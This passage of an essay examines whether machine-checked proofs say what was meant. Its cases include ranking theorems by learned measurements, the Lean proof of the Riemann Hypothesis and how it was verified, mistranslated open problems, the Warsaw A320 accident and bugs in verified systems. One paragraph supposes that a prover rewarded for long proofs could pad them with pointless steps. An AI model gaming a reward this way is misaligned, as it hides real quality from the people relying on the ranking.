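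Gangloff considered whether the judge had just memorized famous statements. If so, its lead should have been largest on the landmark theorems and small or absent on the undergraduate curriculum, but it was about the same on every list. Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned the *canon*, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. Membership in the canon depends on what mathematicians do, so it can't be measured from a theorem or its proof.

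This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't completely rule out memory. Undergraduate theorems appear in many textbooks, and the model's training data may have included Mathlib's lists. The evidence against memory is better for ordinary research, where the judge was no worse at telling which results the authors would highlight in papers that appeared after the model's release than in earlier ones.

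Qwen2.5 was also well behind the best models of late 2026. A larger 2024 model, Llama 3.1, gave similar results, but Gangloff didn't test a current one. The near tie on marked and named theorems might disappear with a better judge. The combined score is probably a lower limit on what a program can do, since a stronger judge could only add to what the measurements already provide.

### How much the three groups agree

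Gangloff also fitted a single set of weights to all three labels together, to see how much each group's choices have in common. On the marked theorems, these shared weights had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.783 for weights that also allowed for that group's own preferences. Counting only the improvement over guessing, the shared weights keep

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 91%

of the signal. The same calculation gives 99% for the lists and 98% for the named theorems.

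The figures of 91% to 99% mean that the theorems the three groups choose have similar measurements, although the groups mostly choose different theorems. All three tend to pick new results with explicit hypotheses. The proofs of these results are long relative to their statements, rest on a long chain of earlier work and draw on several areas.

The shared weights had an advantage in this test because Gangloff fitted them partly on each group's own choices. Predicting one group's choices from another's alone is harder, but by the same formula, weights fitted on one group's choices still kept between 73% and 95% of the signal for another.

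Surprisingly, different areas of mathematics didn't seem to have different standards, even though one might expect algebraists to value classifications and probabilists to value sharp estimates. When Gangloff gave each area its own weights, the predictions got slightly worse. Each area has far fewer examples than the whole library, so small differences could have gone undetected. Individual mathematicians did differ in taste. Among 500 authors with many papers, the kinds of results an author highlighted in one half of their papers resembled those in the other half slightly but consistently more than chance or subject would explain.

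The agreement also extends in part to Metamath, a separate library with its own contributors and a different logical system. Gangloff applied Mathlib's weights to it using only the five measurements both libraries share. These weights scored 0.769 on Metamath's version of the 100 famous theorems, almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself. They did worse than guessing on theorems with names like "commutative law", because most of these are elementary rules with short proofs.

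### What a prover could choose without knowing about people

According to Step 2, choosing statements well takes knowledge of the world and of human purposes. The Metamath result is good evidence against this for a large part of pure mathematics, because none of its five measurements requires a language model or any information about mathematicians. People could work out a weight for each measurement and give the weights to a domain-confined prover, which would learn almost nothing about people from them. Even taking the canon into account needn't require a world model. Gangloff suggests using lists like the Erdős problems to record whether a theorem settles a known question and how long that question had been open, and people could supply those dates too.

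However, the prover can use all of these measurements only after it has proved a statement, and for a conjecture it has only the statement. Measurements of the statement alone scored about 0.8 for the listed and named theorems, but only 0.67 for the marked ones. A prover that uses little compute could partly avoid this problem by proving everything it can and ranking the results afterward. In Alice's design, people receive only a yes or no, not the proof, so the ranking would have to happen inside the sealed machine.

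A bigger difficulty is that people had already judged each of the 237,000 theorems in the test worth writing down, even if only as a step toward something else. A program that generates its own statements starts with a much worse collection, as Wang and Fajtlowicz both found.

Gangloff ran one experiment that comes closer to this situation. For each of 1,467 singled-out theorems, a language model wrote duller versions, such as special cases and weaker statements, and an automatic prover confirmed that they were true. Nearly all of the measurements' apparent success at picking out the original came from measuring how well a statement fitted the text before it in the file, where the author was leading up to that theorem. Without this clue, the measurements ranked the original first in 33% of cases, compared with 34% for the judge and 21% for guessing.

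Even that small advantage didn't carry over to new kinds of variant. When Gangloff left special cases out of the training data, the model ranked the special case above the real theorem in 84% of pairs. It had learned to recognize how the language model that produced the variants wrote each kind, rather than what made the original better. A program searching for conjectures has to make this sort of choice constantly, because every good theorem has many dull variants.

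The ranking could also get worse once a program was rewarded for scoring well on it. Mathlib's contributors had no reason to make their proofs longer than necessary, so a long proof in their work indicates real difficulty. A program rewarded for long proofs could add pointless steps. FERMAT's learned formulas rated equality too highly without anyone intending it, even though the search had selected them for finding good concepts.

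The measurements are much weaker predictors for research papers, where most proofs are informal. Gangloff used about 20,000 papers from 2010 to 2018 to try to predict which results authors would state in their introductions. Measurements of the statement scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, while measurements of the proof scored 0.63 and the judge scored 0.67. The results are weaker partly because informal proofs leave out many of the steps and references that Lean requires, so this gap might shrink if more authors formalized their work. The comparison is also harder because a paper's main theorem competes with other results that its authors thought worth publishing.

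All the labels record what mathematicians value in mathematics. Gangloff acknowledges that the labels don't represent applied mathematicians or the scientists who use their results. Gangloff also cites a survey of experts on geometry theorems, which found that they care about usefulness as well as depth, surprise and beauty. None of the 15 measurements shows whether a theorem would help an engineer or a doctor.

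Suppose the prover has proved that one program sorts the hospital's waiting list from the lowest urgency number to the highest, and that another sorts it from the highest to the lowest. The two statements are equally long, as are their proofs, and the proofs rest on the same earlier results. A ranking based on these measurements would give both statements the same score, even though only one of the programs puts the patients in most danger first.

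## Whether the formal statement says what was meant: the Riemann Hypothesis and mistranslated problems

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. It dates from 1742, and nobody has proved it. Suppose a student translates it into Lean but forgets "greater than 2":

for every even number n, there are primes p and q such that p + q = n.

The smallest sum of two primes is 2 + 2 = 4, so the statement fails at n = 2. An automatic prover would find this counterexample at once, and Lean would accept the refutation, which is valid but shows nothing about Goldbach's conjecture.

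Lean's own conventions can cause similar accidents. The difference of two natural numbers in Lean has to be another natural number, and natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean sets 3 − 5 equal to 0. Now take the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. The student might write it as

there are infinitely many pairs of different primes p and q such that (p − q)² ≤ 4.

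With ordinary subtraction this is a fair translation, because 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1. With Lean's subtraction, (3 − 101)² is 0, so 3 forms a suitable pair with every larger prime. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, so the formal statement is easy to prove, although the original problem is still open.

An expert would be suspicious in both cases, since a conjecture that has been open for generations shouldn't be settled in a second. A mistake that turns a very hard problem into a fairly hard one is more likely to go unnoticed, because the proof is still difficult to find and looks like a real achievement.

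### The Riemann Hypothesis in one line of Lean

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the problem Alice suggested for her oracle. He found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude and published it only as a Lean library of about 17 million lines. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later described the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that a widely quoted page count for a written version was his joke.

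People had chosen the problem long before, and the Clay Mathematics Institute put a $1 million prize on it in 2000. Alpöge decided to attempt it and, by his own account, steered Claude toward the right approach before Claude overtook him near the end. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof depends on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reads the same announcement as crediting Claude with the chain itself.

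The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and returns another. A complex number is a point in a plane, and its horizontal coordinate is called its real part. The points where the zeta function equals zero control how evenly the primes are spread. Mathlib already contained a one-line definition of the hypothesis, and Alpöge used it unchanged. Piece by piece, it means this:

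| Part of the definition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

The zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann's conjecture was about the other zeros. If the definition did not exclude these *trivial zeros*, the formal statement would be false, with −2 as a counterexample, just as 2 is a counterexample to the careless version of Goldbach. The definition uses n + 1 instead of n because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.

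The zeta function has no value at s = 1, since it grows without limit nearby. A Lean function has to return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns zeta a value there. The formal statement excludes s = 1, so readers don't have to check whether that value is zero.

Even the 1/2 could have been wrong, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, which makes 1/2 equal to 0. Here the other side of the equation is a real number, so Lean uses ordinary division and the statement refers to the correct line.

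Ordinary English is often less exact than Mathlib's definition, where "for every" allows no exceptions. In earlier work on the hypothesis, in the summer of 2026, Claude raised the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove to lie on the line. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* explained that even a proof for 100 percent of the zeros would not have settled the hypothesis, because 100 percent can still leave exceptions. For example, only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are perfect squares, and the share keeps shrinking toward zero as one counts higher. In this sense 100 percent of whole numbers are not squares, although there are infinitely many squares.

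A reader also has to trust that `riemannZeta` is the Riemann zeta function. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe developing the theory of this function in Mathlib. They stated the Riemann Hypothesis and proved Dirichlet's theorem, which guarantees infinitely many primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. A serious mistake in their definitions would probably have made that proof fail.

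There is an even better reason to trust the name. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathlib contains a proof that `riemannZeta` equals this sum there, and another that it is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. By a classical theorem, only one function has both properties. So a reader who knows that theorem can confirm that Mathlib has the right function without following how Mathlib constructs it.

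### Matching the theorem to the definition

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof that someone has "checked in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them: Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? People have to answer the first, but machines can answer the rest.

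An earlier claim shows why Buzzard asked about *exactly* that statement. In May 2025, González (2025) announced in *MENTA v6* a full formalization of a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, with no use of `sorry`, the word that stands in for a missing proof in Lean. Five minutes later another user, Michael Rothgang, pointed to a line whose comment called it a stub of the zeta function, meaning a placeholder to be replaced later. Lean accepts theorems about a placeholder, whatever its name.

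To rule out a substitution of this kind, volunteers wrote a *challenge* file that imports only Mathlib and states Alpöge's five main theorems, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Two independent tools found that these statements, including the definitions they use, exactly match what his library proves. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. These tests would have exposed any redefinition of the zeta function in Alpöge's library.

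The statements are much smaller than the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the challenge at about 0.35 gigabytes, including everything it needs from Mathlib, and the proof at 61.6 gigabytes. The challenge still includes 51,692 definitions and lemmas, far more than anyone would read for this purpose. But they come from a library that many people build on, so any mistake in them has had many chances to cause visible problems.

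That leaves a possible flaw in the kernel. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times points out, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. One version, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. By 22 November, according to Maier, three more independent kernels had accepted it, and Lean's own checker had replayed every file without finding an error.

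In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof on 21 November. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the certificate. The review took about a day, partly because experts had vetted the definition well before Alpöge needed it. Hindustan Times had expected the review to take weeks.

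The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's four other theorems concern the same question for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function used to study primes in sequences like 3, 7, 11, 15. They also passed the machine checks. But mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for much wider families of functions, which Maier notes the proof doesn't cover. Alpöge expects his method to go further but has not yet shown that it does. The Clay Institute also has its own conditions for the prize, including publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians.

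### Why one line was enough

People who trust the definition don't have to trust anything else in Alpöge's code. Maier says the library contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Some of the lemmas may be pointless or misleadingly named, but none of this affects the conclusion.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels had accepted it by the next day and that its five theorem statements are identical to the old ones, so nobody had to examine the definition again.

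A proof in ordinary prose takes far longer to check. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They were still working through it in late November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But they can learn from it as they read. Most mathematicians at first learned little more from the Lean proof than they would have from Alice's oracle, namely that the hypothesis is provable. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of several AI models. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved.

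This case is encouraging for step 3 of the objection, which is about how fast people can supply knowledge of what to prove. A person can read the definition in a minute, and it was enough to specify what a proof of 17 million lines had to establish. But the Riemann Hypothesis is unusually easy to formalize correctly, because it has few parts and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for over a century. People also wrote the Lean statement before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen an easier version.

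A project that formalizes a whole library needs far more human reading. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had translated the Stacks Project, a large reference work on algebra and geometry, into Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that about 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines. The translation is nearly as long as Alpöge's library, but readers want to use thousands of its statements, and each has to match the original. If every page held one definition or theorem and the agents got 99% of them right, there would still be about 77 mistakes. A mistake in a definition would also affect every later theorem that uses it.

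Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, wants the definitions not to "fight with each other". Lean helps with this, because a definition that doesn't fit the others tends to make later proofs fail. But consistent definitions can still describe something slightly different from what the book describes.

### Problems that turned out easier than intended

The Erdős problems are less famous than the Riemann Hypothesis, and far fewer people have examined their wording. In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, Harmonic's prover. He used the Lean statement from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's open library of unsolved problems. Aristotle proved the statement without further help, but the proof was surprisingly short.

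The problem is about sums of powers. Take the numbers 3, 4 and 7, and for each of them collect every sum of its distinct powers. One may then pick at most one number from each collection and add them up. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be reached in this way. It applies to any list of whole numbers d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ, all different and at least 3, with

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

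For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power, since any number to the power zero is 1. If it does, the collection for 3 begins 1, 3, 4, 9, and the collections for 4 and 7 also contain 1, so 6 can be written as 4 + 1 + 1. If the powers start at 3, 4 and 7, no sum equals 6, and small gaps in general become much harder to fill. The numbers on the list must then also have no common factor, because if they were all even, for example, every sum would be even.

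Erdős and three colleagues asked the harder question in a 1996 paper. In two later papers, Erdős stated the problem in an easier form that allows 1. Aristotle solved the easier form, which Terence Tao observed follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Alexeev concluded that Aristotle had solved a version of the problem, but not *the* version. The harder question remained open.

The Lean translation followed the wording in Erdős's own papers, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. To notice it, a reader had to know the 1996 paper or wonder why Erdős would have asked something so easy.

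Statements of open problems are also harder to test than ordinary definitions. Loeffler and Stoll could test their zeta function by proving theorems about it, but a conjecture in DeepMind's library has no proof, so a mistake in it can stay hidden until someone tries to prove or refute it with a prover. Provers are therefore useful for finding mistranslations, since a surprisingly easy proof or refutation is a reason to recheck the statement. This works well for the careless version of Goldbach, but less well when the mistake makes the problem only somewhat easier, because the proof may then look about as hard as people expected.

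Some differences between a formal statement and the original are harmless. The American Institute of Mathematics has a list of problems in Lean that includes the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function is simple, meaning that the function's derivative isn't zero there. The formal version covers all zeros. According to a comment in the file, the question is really about the nontrivial ones, and the proof for the trivial ones is classical, so the formal version only adds a case that is already known.

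People can also disagree about what the original problem was. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution, checked in Lean, to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. The problem is to determine whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down. OpenAI's solution concerned a fluid with an outside force acting on it. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* describes the proof as logically flawless but reports a debate about whether it answers the original question. The Clay Institute's official description allows an outside force in the versions that call for a proof of breakdown, so a solution can follow the official text and still disappoint people who wanted to know what a fluid does without one. Lean can't resolve this disagreement because it is about which question mattered.

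### How often translations miss the meaning

In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts compare 859 formal statements with their English originals. People had written all of the statements by hand for two collections used to test provers. The experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the statements in miniF2F, which consists mostly of competition problems, and 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which draws on undergraduate textbooks.

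Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) also examined miniF2F in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* and found discrepancies in more than half of its problems. They applied a broader standard, counting simplifications as well as outright errors, and they looked for faults in the English versions too. Suppose a competition asks for the smallest number with some property, and the formal version asks only for a proof that the smallest such number is 17. A reviewer might accept this because the statement is true and concerns the right property, or reject it because finding the 17 was the hard part. The error rate that reviewers find in a collection therefore depends a good deal on what they think a translation is for.

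Ospanov and colleagues then tested what happens when an AI has to start from the English text, translate it and prove the result. Earlier publications had reported success rates of up to 97% for translation and 69% for proof. If success at one were independent of success at the other, an AI should manage about

0.97 × 0.69 ≈ 67%

of the problems. The best result was about 36%. Ospanov and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to mismatches between the English and formal statements. After they had corrected the collection, the best result rose to 70%.

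These results are for systems from 2025, and newer models probably translate better. But even a better model needs the definitions of the terms in a problem. Google DeepMind's research agent, for example, misread many of the Erdős problems because it didn't have the definitions on Bloom's site.

In all these studies, somebody had to decide which translations were faithful. Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers who need to check thousands of translations usually use another language model to judge them, and a smaller set of human labels to check that model's reliability. If the human labels are too lenient, the model will look more reliable than it is. Errors in hand-written statements also distort results when researchers use those statements as an answer key. A model that translated a ProofNet exercise correctly could be marked wrong because the official translation was one of the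 38.5% with errors.

### Translating back and proving versions equivalent

An easy way to check a translation is to have a second model turn the formal statement back into English and compare the result with the original. For the careless version of Goldbach, the second model should produce "every even number is the sum of two primes", and a reader may notice that "greater than 2" is missing. Someone who can't read Lean can still use this test.

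The test depends on the second model describing the formal statement as written. The model may describe (p − q)² as the square of the difference, which is what the expression nearly always means, and not mention how Lean defines subtraction. It may also rely on the name `zeta` and give the textbook definition, even if the file contains a stub. Renaming everything first helps, because the model then has to work from the definitions. But problem 124 would have passed even with the names changed, since its Lean statement matched Erdős's later papers.

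Another approach is to prove two versions of a statement equivalent, as the programming students did with their two definitions of "sorted". There is a second Lean version of the Riemann Hypothesis that could serve for this. Gomes and Kontorovich stated it through the *eta function*, which is the zeta sum with alternating signs:

1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − 1/4^s + …

This sum converges whenever the real part of s is positive, so it avoids the more complicated construction that the zeta function needs. In their version, if the eta function is zero at s and the real part of s lies strictly between 0 and 1, then that real part is 1/2. The upper bound must be strict because the eta function has extra zeros with real part exactly 1, for example near 1 + 9.06i, which would refute a version that included that boundary. Anyone who tried to prove such a faulty version equivalent to Mathlib's would soon get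 stuck and find the mistake.

However, equivalence is useless as a test once both statements have been proved, because a prover can show that A implies B by ignoring A and using the proof of B. In this sense, Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4, and so is the Riemann Hypothesis since November 2026. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a machine's translation and a human one as the same only if each can be derived from the other using a restricted set of proof steps. This test can reject a good translation that is worded very differently from the human one.

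Equivalence is much better evidence when people proved it beforehand. Robin's inequality is a well-known statement that holds exactly if the Riemann Hypothesis does. If σ(n) is the sum of all the divisors of n, then for every n greater than 5040,

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n,

where e^γ is a constant, about 1.781. Maier reports that an existing formalization already connected this inequality to the hypothesis, and that together with Alpöge's proof it yields Robin's inequality in Lean. The connection didn't depend on his proof, so if Mathlib's definition had been weaker than the real hypothesis, the inequality would probably not have followed from it.

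Readers can also check the inequality on a few numbers. The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, which is below the bound of about 39,878. The divisors of 5040 add up to 19,344, which is above the bound of about 19,237. The statement therefore needs the condition "greater than 5040", just as Goldbach's conjecture needs "greater than 2".

This works for the Riemann Hypothesis because mathematicians have known of statements equivalent to it for decades. Most new statements have no such history. Two translations of the same English sentence can also share its mistake. If a formalizer had translated problem 124 from Erdős's later papers in two different ways, both versions would have let 1 count as a power.

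Sometimes the person who posed a problem can say what they meant, as Ben Green did when DeepMind's agent solved the wrong version of his problem. Erdős has died, so nobody can ask him why his later papers on problem 124 differ from the 1996 paper.

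## Requirements about the world: the Warsaw landing accident and verified systems that failed

A reader can check a formal version of Goldbach's conjecture against the English sentence, but has to check the specification of an aircraft's braking system against runways, tires and weather, because a requirement is a condition in the world. In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained how a specification must relate to the requirement behind it.

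### Zave and Jackson's formula

Zave and Jackson separate the *machine*, which is the computer system that people want to build, from the *environment*. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which summarizes their definitions, explains the environment as the part of the real world that is relevant to the project. The requirement, R, is about the environment. The specification, S, can mention only what the machine senses and controls. The connection between them is K, the *domain knowledge*, which consists of facts about how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. The specification is good enough if

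K, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from K and S together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson validation formula.

For the hospital's waiting list, the three parts are:

- R: the patients in the most danger see a doctor first.
- S: the program lists patients from the lowest urgency number to the highest.
- K: nurses at every desk give the lowest numbers to the patients in the most danger, and doctors follow the list.

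R follows from K and S, but K is false at the desk that numbers its patients the other way round. Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" for requirements, not just the most important thing. The hospital's requirement, for example, mentions patients and doctors but no program.

Someone also has to explain what the formal terms refer to. Zave and Jackson call such an explanation a *designation*, and it has to be informal because it connects a symbol to something in the world. A designation for "the aircraft is on the runway" might require contact with one wheel or with all of them. At Warsaw, the aircraft met the second condition nine seconds after the first.

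### Flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with 70 people aboard. The accident became a standard example in Jackson's writing.

The aircraft, an Airbus A320, had three ways to slow down on the ground: wheel brakes, *ground spoilers* and *thrust reversers*. The spoilers were panels that rose from the wings and destroyed their lift, so that the aircraft's weight pressed on the wheels. The reversers turned the engines' thrust forward. Reverse thrust is catastrophic in the air, as O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements* explains, so the designers locked the reversers until the aircraft had landed.

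The computer could not observe a landing directly, but it could read sensors in the landing gear. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) lists the conditions for each device, once the pilots had selected it:

| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots |
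| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main landing gears are turning fast enough |

It took a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress each shock absorber. For the reversers, the formula then looks like this:

- R: the reversers are available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- K: both main landing gears carry at least 6,300 kg exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
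- S: the reversers are available exactly when both main landing gears carry at least 6,300 kg.

Again, R follows from K and S. In an ordinary landing, K becomes true almost at once, because the wings lose lift as the aircraft slows and settles onto its wheels.

The crew of flight 2904 had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction. Ladkin's notes in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explain that pilots often fly faster after such a warning, to have a reserve if the wind suddenly reduces their airspeed. If the airspeed doesn't drop, they arrive too fast and the wings keep holding the aircraft up over the runway. The crew added about 20 knots. They also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 meters along the 2,800-meter runway. The left landing gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525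 meters.

During those nine seconds the aircraft was moving on the runway in the ordinary sense, but K was false. The two landing gears had to carry 12,600 kg between them, about a fifth of the aircraft's weight, while the wings were still supporting too much of it. The spoilers could have removed this lift, but the computer kept them down until enough of it had gone.

The second condition for the spoilers, that the wheels on both sides be turning fast, wasn't met either. Retellings often blame this on the wet runway, and the Main Commission thinks the tires were sliding on a film of water, probably from the start. The wheel brakes began to work only about four seconds after the left wheels touched. But even on a dry runway, the reversers would have stayed locked while the left landing gear carried too little weight.

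The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 meters beyond it and caught fire. A passenger and the training captain in the right-hand seat died.

### How much the locked reversers mattered

The aircraft's recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the delay cost. Between the left wheels' touchdown and the end of the runway, it slowed from 79.2 to 37.0 meters per second over 1,275 meters. This is an average deceleration of

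(79.2² − 37.0²) / (2 × 1,275) ≈ 1.92 m/s².

When the right wheels first touched, it was moving at 87.5 meters per second. If it had slowed at the same rate from that moment, it would have needed

87.5² / (2 × 1.92) ≈ 1,990 meters,

and it would have stopped about 2,760 meters along the runway, with 40 meters to spare. That margin is too small to rely on, because the tires might have gripped even less at the higher speed. So the delay may well have decided the outcome, but only because the aircraft had landed so fast and so far along. For a landing at the normal speed, with the maximum permitted tailwind and 6 mm of water on the runway, the operating manual gives a distance of 1,964 meters without reversers.

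The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The crew had switched off the weather radar, didn't react to the cockpit wind display, and tried to brake when they could still have taken off again. The pilot at the controls was being tested after 90 days without flying, and the captain testing him gave him too much freedom.

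The design kept the crew from overriding the lock, and the manual didn't explain how to calculate the landing distance at the higher speed. Both contributed to the accident. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots for windshear, while Airbus's allowed 15, and Airbus warned against keeping the extra speed until touchdown. The tower also gave the crew outdated wind data. The software's condition relied on an assumption that was false that day, but the accident wasn't simply a software failure given these other factors.

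### A valid proof of the wrong condition

According to O'Reilly, the inquiry showed that the braking software had followed its specification. A formal proof that the reversers unlock exactly when both landing gears carry enough weight would have been valid, and the reversers would still have stayed locked for the same nine seconds.

The engineers could even have proved that R follows from K and S, and a checker would have accepted the proof, because R does follow. But the proof would have assumed K, and a checker can't test K by measuring the load on a landing gear in a crosswind. Critics of provably safe systems raised the same objection when they pointed out that the proofs for a Mars rover's software did not cover the weather.

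The exercise could still have been useful. To complete the proof, somebody would have had to write K down, and Lean can list the axioms that a theorem relies on. An engineer could then show a pilot the assumption that "both landing gears carry at least 6,300 kg whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway," and the pilot might point out that this can be false in a crosswind.

Once people know that K can fail, they have to decide what to do about it. If the computer had unlocked the reversers as soon as *either* landing gear carried enough weight, they would have been available at first contact at Warsaw. But an aircraft can touch the runway with one wheel and bounce, or its pilots may decide to take off again, and in both cases available reversers are a danger. Engineers have to weigh one kind of rare accident against another. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus look into letting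 crews override the lock in an emergency, which would move the decision from the software to the pilots. It did not propose a new condition for the software to check.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, which nobody claimed for the A320's braking logic. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service can survive the loss of one. IronFleet and Verdi aim to make the group behave like a single server. Chapar gives the weaker guarantee that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause.

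Fonseca and colleagues read the code, specifications and documentation. They also built a tool that simulates a hostile environment by duplicating and reordering network messages, interrupting disk writes and producing false error reports. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs in just over eight months. The developers confirmed all the reported problems but disputed whether one was a bug.

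| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer | 11 | A server accepted a duplicated message and restored old data |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The *shim layer* is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Its bugs came from false assumptions about the operating system and network, so most of the 16 bugs resemble the fault at Warsaw.

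The duplicated message in Chapar is a good example. A first user stores "NA" under some key and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key. If the network then delivers the "NA" message again, the server overwrites "Request" with "NA", and a third user can see the reply but not the request it answers. Chapar's algorithm relied on the network delivering every message exactly once, but the servers used UDP, a simple way to send messages over the internet that doesn't ensure this. The developers answered that Chapar's guarantee holds if the stated conditions on communication are met. In Zave and Jackson's terms, they had correctly proved that R follows from K and S, but K was false.

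Another false assumption was that memory never runs out. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server that tried to update it crashed. The function responsible came from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use.

One of the two specification bugs was a test that could never fail. In a sample program for Chapar, one user uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded". Another user who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The program was meant to check for the photo, but it instead checked that the post was not empty, after already confirming that the post contained "Uploaded".

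IronFleet's developers disputed the other one. A client that gets no answer may send its request again, and if the request is "add one to the counter", carrying it out twice gives the wrong total. IronFleet's program handled this correctly, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues removed the protection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about this and that the guarantee, as they understood it, didn't cover repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues thought most people who write applications would expect it to.

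The faults in the verification tools were more basic. One tool read only the first of two messages, and the second reported that the prover had crashed. The tool would then pass any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The separate kernels that recheck Lean proofs guard against this kind of mistake.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to program, and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, and 12 of those 555 bugs were in the corresponding protocol code. The totals aren't comparable, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users and features. But a bug in verified code can reach users only if a fault in the specification or the tools happens to hide it, while a bug in the shim layer can reach them without any second fault. The study covered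 only three research prototypes, so the proportions could easily be different elsewhere.

### A compression program that AI agents verified

A case from 2026 followed the same pattern. AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the result correct. *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* prints a central theorem, which applies to any data smaller than a gigabyte:

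decompress(compress(data)) = data.

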